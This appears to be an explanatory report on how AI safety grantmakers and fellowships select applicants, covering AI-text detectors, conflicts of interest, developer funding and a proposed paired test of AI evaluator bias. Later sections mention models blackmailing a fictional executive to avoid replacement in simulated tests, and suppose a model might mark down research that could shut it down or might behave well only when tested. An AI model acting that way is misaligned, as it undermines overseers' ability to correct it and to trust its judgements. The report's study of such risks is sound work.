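Most of the extra NIH publications were not highly cited. The researchers also checked whether AI merely makes different ideas sound alike. The AI-rewritten abstracts from 2021 were about as distinctive as the originals, so the lower distinctiveness in later years probably reflects the ideas as well as the wording.

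Qian and colleagues describe their results as correlations because a researcher might write an ambitious proposal by hand and use AI for a routine one. The results don't show that AI made researchers less original, although Times Higher Education reported them under the headline *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). A proposal may also be distinctive because it is confused, so distance from recent grants is not the same as quality.

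The NIH result suggests that applicants may have good reason to use AI even if it narrows the overall range of ideas. That narrowing would be a loss for an AI safety funder that hopes to find neglected approaches. The corrigibility fund's manager noticed that many applications resembled each other and was most excited by those that didn't, but nobody knows how much AI contributed to the similarity.

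### What MATS's detector found

MATS ran applicants' written answers for summer 2026 through Pangram, a tool that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Pangram flagged at least one answer as AI-generated for 772 (37%) of the 2,104 applicants whose text it analysed, according to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* Pangram flagged 7% to 12% of writing samples but about half of the answers on technical governance.

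The theory-of-change question had the most answers. Mentors ranked 5.1% of the 430 applicants whose answer Pangram flagged, compared with 9.7% of the 1,546 whose answer seemed entirely human.

These figures don't establish that anyone penalised AI text. Applicants who used AI may have been weaker, AI may have made their answers worse, or reviewers may have recognised the style and disliked it. MATS acknowledges that it can't separate poor content from a penalty, yet concludes that "the current implicit penalty seems to work". That conclusion requires evidence that there was a penalty and that the applicants it disadvantaged were weaker.

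Much of the difference arose before mentors saw the applications. Among applicants on the empirical track who reached the mentors, the detector's score only weakly predicted who would be ranked (AUC 0.55). Flagged applicants also had lower composite scores, averaging 1.47 against 1.69 for unflagged applicants. A language model produced the scores behind that composite, so any bias towards AI-style writing was too weak to offset the other differences between the two groups.

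### How a detector can hurt non-native speakers

The detector may also be wrong. MATS warns that false positives are especially likely for non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT or Grammarly to edit their own writing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 native and 1,000 non-native speakers apply, and 300 in each group have AI write their answer. The detector catches 95% of the AI-written answers. Among applicants who wrote their own answer, it wrongly flags 1% of native speakers and 10% of non-native speakers.

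| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written answers flagged | 285 of 300 | 285 of 300 |
| Applicants' own answers flagged | 7 of 700 | 70 of 700 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 2% | 20% |

The two groups used AI equally often, but a non-native speaker who followed the rules is ten times as likely to be accused of breaking them. Checking several answers makes a false accusation more likely. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of a false flag, someone who writes three has a 27% chance of at least one. Pangram analysed between two and three answers per MATS applicant on average, so counting people with "at least one flagged answer" creates more chances for false positives.

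A detector can also mislead evaluators when it correctly flags AI-written text. Someone might spend a week developing an idea in Portuguese, then ask AI to translate it into English. The detector would correctly flag the translation, but an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the applicant hadn't done the thinking.

MATS could learn more by asking a random sample of flagged and unflagged applicants to explain their answers in a short call. The interviewer shouldn't know who was flagged. If the two groups understood their answers equally well, a flag would be a poor reason to reject anyone.

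### Penalise AI-written text, or judge the content alone?

Evaluators who penalise AI-written text argue that the application is partly a test of the applicant. When a fellowship asks applicants why they rank AI risks in a certain order, its evaluators want to see the applicants' own reasoning, which an AI-written answer doesn't provide. The corrigibility fund's manager also thinks obviously AI-written text often shows that the applicant lacks motivation or didn't notice how bad the text is. A penalty might discourage people from sending dozens of careless applications, leaving evaluators more time for everyone else.

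People who would judge only the content reply that a good research idea is equally valuable whoever wrote the sentences, and that researchers will also use AI in the job itself. They also argue that a penalty mostly catches people who use AI clumsily, since the manager doesn't object to AI-written applications that read as if a human expert wrote them. Making AI text sound human is harder for people who aren't fluent in the language, so the penalty falls more heavily on them.

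MATS's figures support both sides to some extent. Flagged applicants were about half as likely to be ranked, so a flag may help an evaluator decide where to look more closely. But mentors ranked about 22 people whose theory-of-change answer was flagged. Rejecting everyone with a flagged answer would have removed about one in eight of the ranked applicants in this group.

The right policy probably depends on what the text is for. An employer testing writing or reasoning can ban AI for that task and, ideally, supervise applicants while they do it. A grantmaker choosing between research plans has less reason to care who wrote the prose, and can ask about the plan in a call.

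Neither argument justifies a penalty that applicants don't know about. A secret penalty can't discourage AI use. If the aim is to see applicants' own reasoning, they need to know that they should write for themselves. If only the content should count, there should be no penalty. A hidden rule also favours people with friends in the field who can warn them.

Asking applicants to disclose AI use and then quietly penalising them for it is unfair because it punishes honesty. One essay competition in the neighbouring effective altruism community allowed AI use as long as entrants disclosed it. The organisers later removed about half of the essays from the public list. They said they had filtered for quality and not strictly for AI use, though the two were correlated. An entrant who had disclosed AI help complained that nobody had announced this standard before the deadline. The essay may well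 have been weak, but the entrant had no way to know whether the disclosure had counted against it.

MATS itself suggests a clearer policy, which could deter AI use and be fairer. A good policy would specify whether applicants may use AI to edit, translate or draft, whether the organisation runs a detector, and what happens to flagged applications. It would also let applicants respond before the organisation rejects them because of a flag.

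The big American science funders publish different rules on AI use in applications. Since July 2025, NIH has refused to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as an applicant's original work, though it allows limited help. Applicants have to guess how much help is "substantial". NSF encourages applicants to disclose AI use but doesn't require it, and holds them responsible for accuracy and originality.

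### What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act treats systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Suppliers and employers will have to meet requirements such as human oversight and record-keeping. For recruitment systems, the EU has postponed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The Act's high-risk list doesn't mention research grants, so an AI safety employer may face duties that a funder using the same model does not. Fellowships could count as employment or training, depending on how they work.

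In the United States, the rules vary by state and city. New York City has required yearly bias audits of many automated hiring tools since 2023. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, for which Bone and colleagues found the most consistent bias. California updated its employment discrimination rules in October 2025 to cover automated systems explicitly. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell applicants when they use AI.

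One closely watched lawsuit is against Workday, whose software many companies use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after employers using Workday turned him down for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:30 in the morning, which made him suspect no person had read his application. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue, partly on the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' "agent", according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*.

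On 22 June 2026 she rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to have claims dismissed, as Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports. She allowed claims under California law to proceed even for applicants and jobs outside the state, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stresses that she did not rule on whether Workday discriminated.

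The plaintiffs argue that the software can disadvantage people through indirect clues such as employment gaps, much as the college someone attended can reveal their race. Workday denies the claims and told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its tools assess only qualifications and that its customers control hiring decisions. If the plaintiffs win, both the suppliers of screening software and the employers who use it may be held responsible for its effects.

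Research funders also have to protect applicants' unpublished ideas. In 2023 NIH banned its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write critiques, and NSF told reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools it hadn't approved. A reviewer who pastes a proposal into a commercial chatbot sends it to another company, and the applicant may never find out. Funders can avoid this by running an open model on their own computers, as in Thelwall's test of British proposals, but then they can't use the best commercial models.

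Private AI safety funders can set their own terms. For its second round, the corrigibility fund tells applicants to assume that their applications are public, and it counts a request for privacy slightly against the applicant. This policy makes it easier to use Claude and to share proposals with other funders. But it may deter people whose ideas could be stolen and people with a good safety reason to keep the details private.

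## Can evaluators be fair when their own interests are at stake?

An evaluator can follow every rule on privacy and discrimination and still have a reason to favor or oppose a particular applicant. The applicant may be a friend, or the research may embarrass the evaluator's employer. If the evaluator is a language model, the proposal may be to restrict that model. Funders have written detailed rules about friends and colleagues but have published much less about the interests of AI developers, whose money and staff now play a large part in the field.

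### Friends, colleagues and former employers

Evaluators with a conflict of interest usually disclose it or recuse themselves from the decision. Ordinary workplace policies cover cases such as giving a contract to a brother's company. *COI policies for grantmakers* (2023) argues that grantmakers need further rules, because their whole social circle may see them as a source of money.

The Long-Term Future Fund at first handled conflicts of interest informally. A manager with a possible conflict described it in the voting spreadsheet, and the other managers decided whether that person should withdraw. The others had always agreed with the person's own opinion, so in practice managers judged their own conflicts. In 2020 the fund drafted clearer rules and put them up for discussion in *Request for feedback*.

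| Manager's tie to the applicant | What the draft required |
|---|---|
| Partner now or within the past year, or close family | Recusal |
| Earlier partner, or housemate | Public disclosure if the manager took part and the fund made the grant |
| Close friend, or partner in a project worth at least $10,000 or 50 hours of work | Disclosure |
| Ordinary friend | Nothing |

The draft also encouraged managers to mention ties that could hurt an applicant, such as an old feud or a competing project.

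One commenter found these rules too lax and wanted managers to recuse themselves from judging close friends and current collaborators. The draft's author replied that most grants had only one manager investigating them, and often nobody else knew enough to do it. If that manager withdrew, the grant was much less likely to be made. Strict recusal would therefore penalize applicants for having worked with a grantmaker, and grantmakers for getting to know promising groups. Another commenter saw little harm in recusal, since a recused manager could still pass on information and the others would have to investigate more thoroughly. The author answered that recused people tend to stop arguing for a grant, and that a part-time committee doesn't have time to learn everything they know.

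An example shows what worries each side. Suppose a fund's only interpretability specialist receives ten proposals from strangers and ten from friends, and five in each group are strong.

| Who decides | Strong proposals funded | Weak proposals funded |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist, on strangers | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Specialist, on friends | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Generalist, on the specialist's friends | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
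| Generalist with the specialist's information, on the same friends | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If the specialist decides, a friend with a weak proposal is three times as likely to be funded as a stranger with an equally weak one. Recusal prevents one of those weak grants but also leaves two strong projects unfunded. Recusal is also unfair to friends, because a friend with a strong proposal then has a 60% chance of funding, compared with 80% for a stranger with a strong proposal.

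The last row assumes the specialist gives information without voting, which *COI policies for grantmakers* suggests as a compromise. This works only if the generalist can check the information. "She finished her last two projects on time" is easy to check, but "she is the best person in the area" is not. A generalist who accepts the second claim unchecked has let the specialist decide.

EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, later used a provisional policy that was stricter about recusal but looser about public disclosure of conflicts, which it didn't require. Managers with a conflict stayed out of the discussion and the vote by default, and gave up access to the evaluation so that colleagues could write freely. They could still act as informal references. If nobody else could judge the proposal, EA Funds would try to send it to another good grantmaker, but it preferred an evaluation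 by a manager with a conflict to no evaluation.

Closing the fund created a new conflict of interest. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the managers planned to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, had just founded. Lightcone waived its 3% platform fee and 2% evaluator fee on this money to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The waiver removes a direct payment, but a new platform also benefits from having more money to distribute. The managers justified the transfer by saying that donors had trusted their judgement in particular, and that several of the managers would be evaluating for Lightcone Commons.

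### Disclosure inside the organisation

Coefficient Giving relies mainly on internal disclosure. Under its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, each grant investigator keeps a list of relevant ties, including family, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and people they have mentored. Investigators update the list at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, such as telling the people who approve the grant about the tie, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the case.

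The remedy for a conflict of interest depends partly on whether the organisation has a reasonable alternative reviewer. This is sensible, but as a result safeguards may be weakest in specialised areas, where few people would notice a mistake. If an investigator recommends a former colleague's project and discloses the relationship, the approver, who is usually one person, still has to guess how much it influenced the recommendation.

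The *Relationship Disclosure Policy* of Open Philanthropy (since renamed) argues that ruling out grants to people its staff know would mean losing some of its best opportunities. Open Philanthropy used to publish these ties along with its grants, but it generally stopped in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Privacy is a good reason not to publish a romance, but a weaker reason not to publish a former job that anyone can look up. Without the disclosures, outsiders can't compare how often connected and unconnected applicants succeed.

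Under the policy, staff must also disclose gifts worth more than $50 that they can't politely refuse, and they may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. Coefficient Giving discourages them from joining the boards of organisations it might fund, because board members owe loyalty to the organisation. One commenter on the 2023 guidance disagreed, arguing that a funder may reasonably want some control over a project it pays for. That is a fair argument for taking a seat after the first grant, but not for letting someone already on the board judge whether to make that grant.

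Other funders permit much more. One grantmaking programme quoted in *COI policies for grantmakers* let people propose grants to friends, colleagues and even themselves, though it examined those proposals more closely and ruled out romantic partners. The guidance itself also says that a grantmaker who becomes close to a grantee after a grant should tell them that someone else will decide on any future application. Otherwise the grantee may feel unable to end the relationship.

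### Why recusal costs less in the S-process

In an early round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, recommenders declared their conflicts of interest and voted on them at the first meeting. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about a group but had to stay out of discussions about it and couldn't direct money to it. One recommender thought these restrictions mattered less than one might expect, because any other recommender could still fund the group. When a Long-Term Future Fund manager withdrew, the fund lost its investigator, whereas a group in the S-process loses only one of several possible supporters.

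In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, two of the six reported Main track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, also led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was applying for money. The Main track recommended very little for the institute, while the Freedom track, where neither of them sat, recommended over $1.5 million. We would expect this result if Bourgon and Soares had recused themselves and an outsider was enthusiastic about the institute. It doesn't prove that they recused themselves, because the fund announced the results without describing its conflict-of-interest rules, and the Main track may have given less because the Freedom track was already paying.

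Recusal can't remove every advantage applicants get from ties to evaluators. Recommenders meet repeatedly, and each may hesitate to reject a group led by a fellow recommender whose support they want for another project. Outsiders also can't check anonymous recommenders' ties. At the ARM Fund, managers score a proposal after reading one investigator's assessment, so a hidden tie between that investigator and the applicant could affect several scores.

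### Who chooses when an AI developer pays?

AI developers fund safety research and employ and mentor the people who do it. They also have an interest in the results, because a study might show that a product is dangerous, produce a tool a company can sell, or lead a government to restrict the whole industry.

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total. This is probably OpenAI's largest documented contribution to a shared fund. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the funders. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. AISI didn't name the reviewers or board members when it announced the grants, or explain the funders' role.

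The companies had a formal way to influence the choice, because AISI's application guidance let each funder score proposals by its own criteria. It is unclear whether any company did so. Anthropic and Amazon had been partners since the project began, but AISI announced OpenAI and Microsoft as new partners on the same day as the 60 grants, so OpenAI may have joined when most of the selection was over. OpenAI did pay, but the idea that it steered the money is only a suspicion.

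The grants could support either view. One went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for a system with a component trained to have as little agency as possible. This is close to the opposite of the autonomous agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Another went to two Stanford physicists for a training method that might make models more predictable and might also speed up training, which any developer would welcome. AISI chose these as examples, so they may not be typical of the 60 grants.

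Companies can also influence research after grantees are selected. The UK AISI project offers grantees computing time, credits for using AI models and the possibility of private investment. A researcher who depends on a company's model for the next stage of the work may hesitate to publish harsh findings about it, even if the company had no say in the grant.

The OpenAI Foundation chooses its own grantees, and there is little public information on how. It appears to have no open application process, and in summer 2026 it had about two people working on AI safety grants. It was expected to give $250 million in 2026, or about $125 million per person, far more than at Coefficient. Without a list of grants or a record of the proposals it considered, outsiders can't tell whether the foundation funds OpenAI's critics or has turned them all down.

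Funders that seem independent may have similar interests. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic also invested. Their money also supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic's own grants. Tallinn's support for speed limits and off-switches for AI shows that an investment doesn't necessarily make a funder friendly to developers. But rules for grantmaking staff, such as Coefficient's restrictions on trading, don't remove the donors' interests.

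*Closing the LTFF* says funders want to know how to spend billions of dollars that employees of AI companies may donate. Many of these donors presumably hold shares whose value depends on their employer's success. A fund that hopes for their support has a reason to avoid projects they would dislike, though none of the evidence described here shows a fund doing so.

### The work test from Anthropic

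Developers also select applicants. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a stream at MATS called Megastream. For summer 2026, its staff reviewed about 600 applicants and asked some to take a five-hour research engineering test. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* says Anthropic designed the test. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* gives a more detailed account, which says the test was independent of MATS's own rubric but doesn't name a designer.

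| Result after the test | People | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | 6 | 31.8 |
| Rejected by the stream after the test | 80 | 22.2 |
| Other rejection | 1 | 26.0 |

The people who received offers had scored much higher on the test, so the companies probably relied on it. The 87 applicants spent about 435 hours on the test in total, or more than 70 hours per offer.

Those six offers were about 5% of the 126 that MATS made. About 23 of the 80 people Megastream rejected after the test were ranked by at least one stream, presumably a different one in most cases. So the test decided who could work with the companies, but a poor result didn't end an applicant's chances elsewhere. MATS also found almost no correlation between test scores and its own composite score (0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.26). The test takers had all passed earlier stages, so range restriction may hide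 a stronger relationship. Still, the result gives no sign that MATS's central scoring had adopted the companies' standard.

Anthropic also considered some MATS applicants for its own programme, the Anthropic Fellows Program. Employers normally pick their own trainees, but the conflict becomes more serious if other organisations treat a place on the programme as a general mark of quality, because the company's preferences would then affect who gets jobs and grants that it doesn't pay for. This is plausible, given the weight that AI safety employers give to trusted endorsements.

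### What developers know and what they might prefer

AI developers can often judge research better than anyone else. Their staff know which safeguards would be too slow for a product with millions of users and which ideas have already failed in unpublished experiments. Some research also needs access to a model's internals, which only the developer can provide. A funder that excluded everyone from these companies would lose much of this knowledge, just as strict recusal can remove the one manager who understands a proposal.

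Developers also notice sooner than others when a selection test stops working. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume of Anthropic describes a different take-home test, which the company uses to hire engineers who make its software run faster. More than 1,000 candidates have completed it since early 2024, and Hume has had to redesign it as AI models improved. A small non-profit might keep using a test for months after applicants could use a model to solve it.

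Developers' knowledge makes them useful as evaluators, but it can also lead them to favour their own interests without meaning to. Suppose a reviewer from a developer compares three equally good proposals: one to build a cheap monitor for chatbots, one to check whether developers keep their safety promises, and one to design a system for governments to halt dangerous training. The reviewer understands the monitor best and can see at once who would use it. If the rubric rewards work that others can use, as the Alignment Project's does, the monitor may win even though the reviewer has applied the rubric honestly. The developer can also make the study of safety promises less feasible by refusing to share its records.

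Outsiders would find it hard to prove that a fund was biased against critics. AISI funded about 7.5% of the 800 applications in its first round. Suppose 20 of them had proposed to investigate or restrict developers. Even without bias, there would be about a 21% chance that all 20 were rejected. With 40 such proposals, that chance would fall to about 4%. But if a fund had halved these applicants' chances instead of rejecting them all, it would still be impossible to distinguish from a fair one in a single round.

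A fund could check whether reviewers employed by AI developers judge proposals differently by recording their scores separately from everyone else's. If company reviewers consistently gave lower scores than the others to the same proposals critical of developers, the fund would still have to read their reasons, since they might know of real flaws that the others missed. Meanwhile, it could let company reviewers comment on every proposal but vote only on those that don't affect their employer.

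### What developers tell their models about favouring them

Many funders that want help from AI would use a model made by one of these developers. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to consider legal, financial and reputational harm that its behaviour could cause the company, but otherwise to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. It also asks Claude to show no special leniency when it evaluates other models, including copies of itself. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, bars them from treating revenue for OpenAI or their own preservation as independent goals.

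These rules describe what the companies want, and training may not achieve it. Anthropic's exception is about harm from Claude's own conduct, but a model that has learned to avoid embarrassing its developer might apply the exception too broadly and mark down a proposal to investigate that developer.

*When does Claude sabotage code?* describes a small experiment that tested for a related kind of favouritism, whether Claude writes better code for companies it prefers. Claude received the same eight programming tasks with a copyright notice that named one of 100 companies. The correlations between its preference for a company and the quality of its code were close to zero, whether quality was measured by the share of tests passed (0.03), speed (−0.01) or memory use (0.02).

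This is mildly reassuring about Claude as a programmer, but we can learn little from it about Claude as an evaluator. The sample can't rule out a weak correlation of up to roughly 0.2. An effect specific to one company, such as Anthropic, would also barely change the result of an analysis across 100. And a preference has far more room to influence a score for "importance" than to influence whether code passes a test.

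The corrigibility fund described earlier gave Claude a possible conflict of interest by asking it to judge research on making AI systems accept human correction. Claude was harsher than the manager about as often as it was more generous, so there was no sign of general hostility to this research. But these totals wouldn't show whether Claude preferred the approaches least likely to constrain it.

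### Three sources of the same bias

If Claude gave lower scores to proposals that criticise Anthropic, it might have learned this from its training data, for example if the articles and discussions it read were more favourable to Anthropic than to other companies. Anthropic might also have caused it in post-training, deliberately or by accident. Or Claude might be acting in its own interest by opposing research that could lead to it being monitored, retrained or shut down.

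A low score alone is not enough evidence for the last possibility. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several developers into simulated workplaces where they faced replacement, and many of them blackmailed a fictional executive. The scenarios were artificial and gave the models few alternatives, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not that it is likely in grant review. A model may also repeat a dislike of shutdown that it picked up from fiction about robots, without pursuing any goal.

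| What a funder might observe | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Models from every developer give lower scores to criticism of the same company | Shared training data, or a good reason to study another company instead |
| Only that company's finished model does so, and its raw version does not | Post-training |
| The model marks down plans to restrict itself but not criticism of its developer's business, especially when it believes its score will count | The model's own ends |

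Funders usually can't run the raw versions of commercial models, so only the developer could make the comparison in the second row. The distinction matters because a developer could correct an accidental effect of training once someone reported it, while a model that deliberately hid its preferences might behave well whenever it suspected a test.

### A paired test for AI evaluators

A funder could measure the bias by changing only the company's name in a proposal, much as researchers change the name on a résumé. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test on AI safety proposals.

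Suppose a funder takes 40 past proposals for finding dangerous behaviour in a developer's models. It makes two versions of each, one about Anthropic and one about OpenAI, with the model names changed to match. Claude, GPT and Gemini each score every version 20 times, from 1 to 10, in separate conversations. At about $1 per run, roughly what Stanford Impact Labs paid per application, the 4,800 runs would cost about $4,800. The average scores in the table are invented.

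| Evaluator | Proposal investigates Anthropic | Proposal investigates OpenAI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6.0 | 6.6 | −0.6 |
| GPT | 6.4 | 6.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini | 6.3 | 6.5 | −0.2 |

It would be a mistake to conclude that Claude takes 0.6 points off for criticising Anthropic. Gemini also prefers the OpenAI version, by 0.2 points, perhaps because more people use OpenAI's products. With Gemini as the baseline, the extra penalty is:

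(6.0 − 6.6) − (6.3 − 6.5) = −0.4

By the same calculation, GPT's result is 0.1 points more favourable to the Anthropic version than Gemini's, which could mean that GPT slightly protects OpenAI. Gemini isn't a perfect baseline, since Google has invested in Anthropic. Adding an open model from an organisation with no stake in either company would help.

The funder then has to check that the difference isn't due to chance. Scoring each proposal 20 times makes its score more precise, but the sample size is still 40, not 800. If Claude's extra penalty varies between proposals with a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.6 / √40, or about 0.095. The 95% confidence interval for the penalty is roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points, which excludes zero. GPT's 0.1 points would be too small to distinguish from chance. Measuring an effect to within 0.1 points would take about 140 proposals.

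Even a 0.4-point penalty can greatly reduce a proposal's chance of funding, because AI evaluators often give very similar scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the funder supports the top 7.5%, the penalty cuts a typical proposal's chance of funding from 7.5% to about 2.6%. The same penalty would matter much less if the model only flagged obviously weak applications for a person to check.

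An employer can run the same test on CVs by changing a past job at Anthropic to an equivalent job at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or a bank. If every model rates applicants from AI developers above those from the bank, the likely reason is relevant experience. If only Claude rates applicants from Anthropic above those from OpenAI, favouritism is a better explanation. The employer could also add a line about resigning over safety concerns, to see whether each model gives lower ratings to people who left its own developer in protest.

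To test whether a model favors its own interests, the funder needs more versions of the proposal. Claude could score a proposal to investigate Anthropic's lobbying, one to build an off-switch for Claude, and matching proposals about OpenAI and GPT. If Claude scored the lobbying proposal lower than its OpenAI match, that would suggest loyalty to the company. A larger gap for the off-switch proposal would suggest that the model also favors itself. The funder could also tell the model in some runs that its score will decide the grant, and in others that it is only an exercise, to see whether the stakes affect its answer.

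### What the paired test would miss

Some score differences between paired proposals are legitimate. If Anthropic had already published the results a researcher wants to collect, the Anthropic version would be less useful, and a well-informed model should give it a lower score. Experts could read both versions and remove such cases, but they would have to judge which differences between the versions justify different scores.

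A bias that doesn't depend on the developer's name is the more serious problem. If models from every developer undervalue proposals to slow down AI, replacing "Anthropic" with "OpenAI" won't change the scores, and all the evaluators will appear fair. The funder could compare the AI scores with those of people who have no ties to developers, but people also disagree about whether AI should slow down, and a test for favouritism can't settle that.

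A model might also recognise that it is being tested. Each conversation contains only one version of the proposal, so the model can't compare the two, but an awkwardly changed name or outdated facts may make the proposal look artificial. Using real proposals and editing them carefully would make this less likely. Even a model that behaved well in every realistic test might still behave differently when a decision really threatened it, and more runs of the same test wouldn't reveal this.

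A funder can take precautions before running a test. It can replace the names of companies and models with neutral labels before scoring, use models from at least two developers, and have a person read the proposals on which the models disagree. Labels work poorly when a proposal's subject reveals the company, as a study of Claude's constitution would. Averaging two models' scores would halve a penalty that only one of them applies, but would not reduce a penalty they share.
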